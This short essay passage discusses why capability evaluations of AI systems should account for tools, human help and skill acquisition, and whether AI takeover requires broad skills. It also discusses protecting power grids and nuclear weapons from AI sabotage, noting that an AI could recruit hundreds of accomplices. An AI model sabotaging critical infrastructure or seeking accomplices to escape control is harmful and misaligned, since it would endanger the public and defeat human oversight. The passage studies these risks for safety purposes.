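An AI's lack of a skill is a weak assurance of safety unless the harm requires that skill and the AI has no substitute for it and can't soon acquire it. Evaluators therefore need to test AI systems with the tools and human help they would have in practice. Small changes in the setup can matter, as they did when Robocurve changed how GPT-6 Astra controlled its robot arms.

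Strength in one field is also weak evidence of strength in others. MIRI quotes Bostrom's remark that if we learned that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we would have no idea what it could do. It might just have special programs for solving IQ tests. An AI that proves difficult theorems may still be bad at winning people's trust or noticing that a plan has gone wrong. Someone who argues that such an AI could take over the world needs evidence about those skills too, or a good reason to think it could acquire them. Excellence at AI research would be a good reason to think it could acquire many mental skills.

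Some precautions don't depend on predicting an AI's skills correctly. Davis recommended running power grids and nuclear weapons with conventional programs whose behaviour people understand very well, and protecting those programs from sabotage by AI. He thought this would be much like protecting them from human saboteurs, which people already have to do. That was reasonable in 2014, but an AI could have 700 accomplices, more than all but a few human saboteurs could gather.
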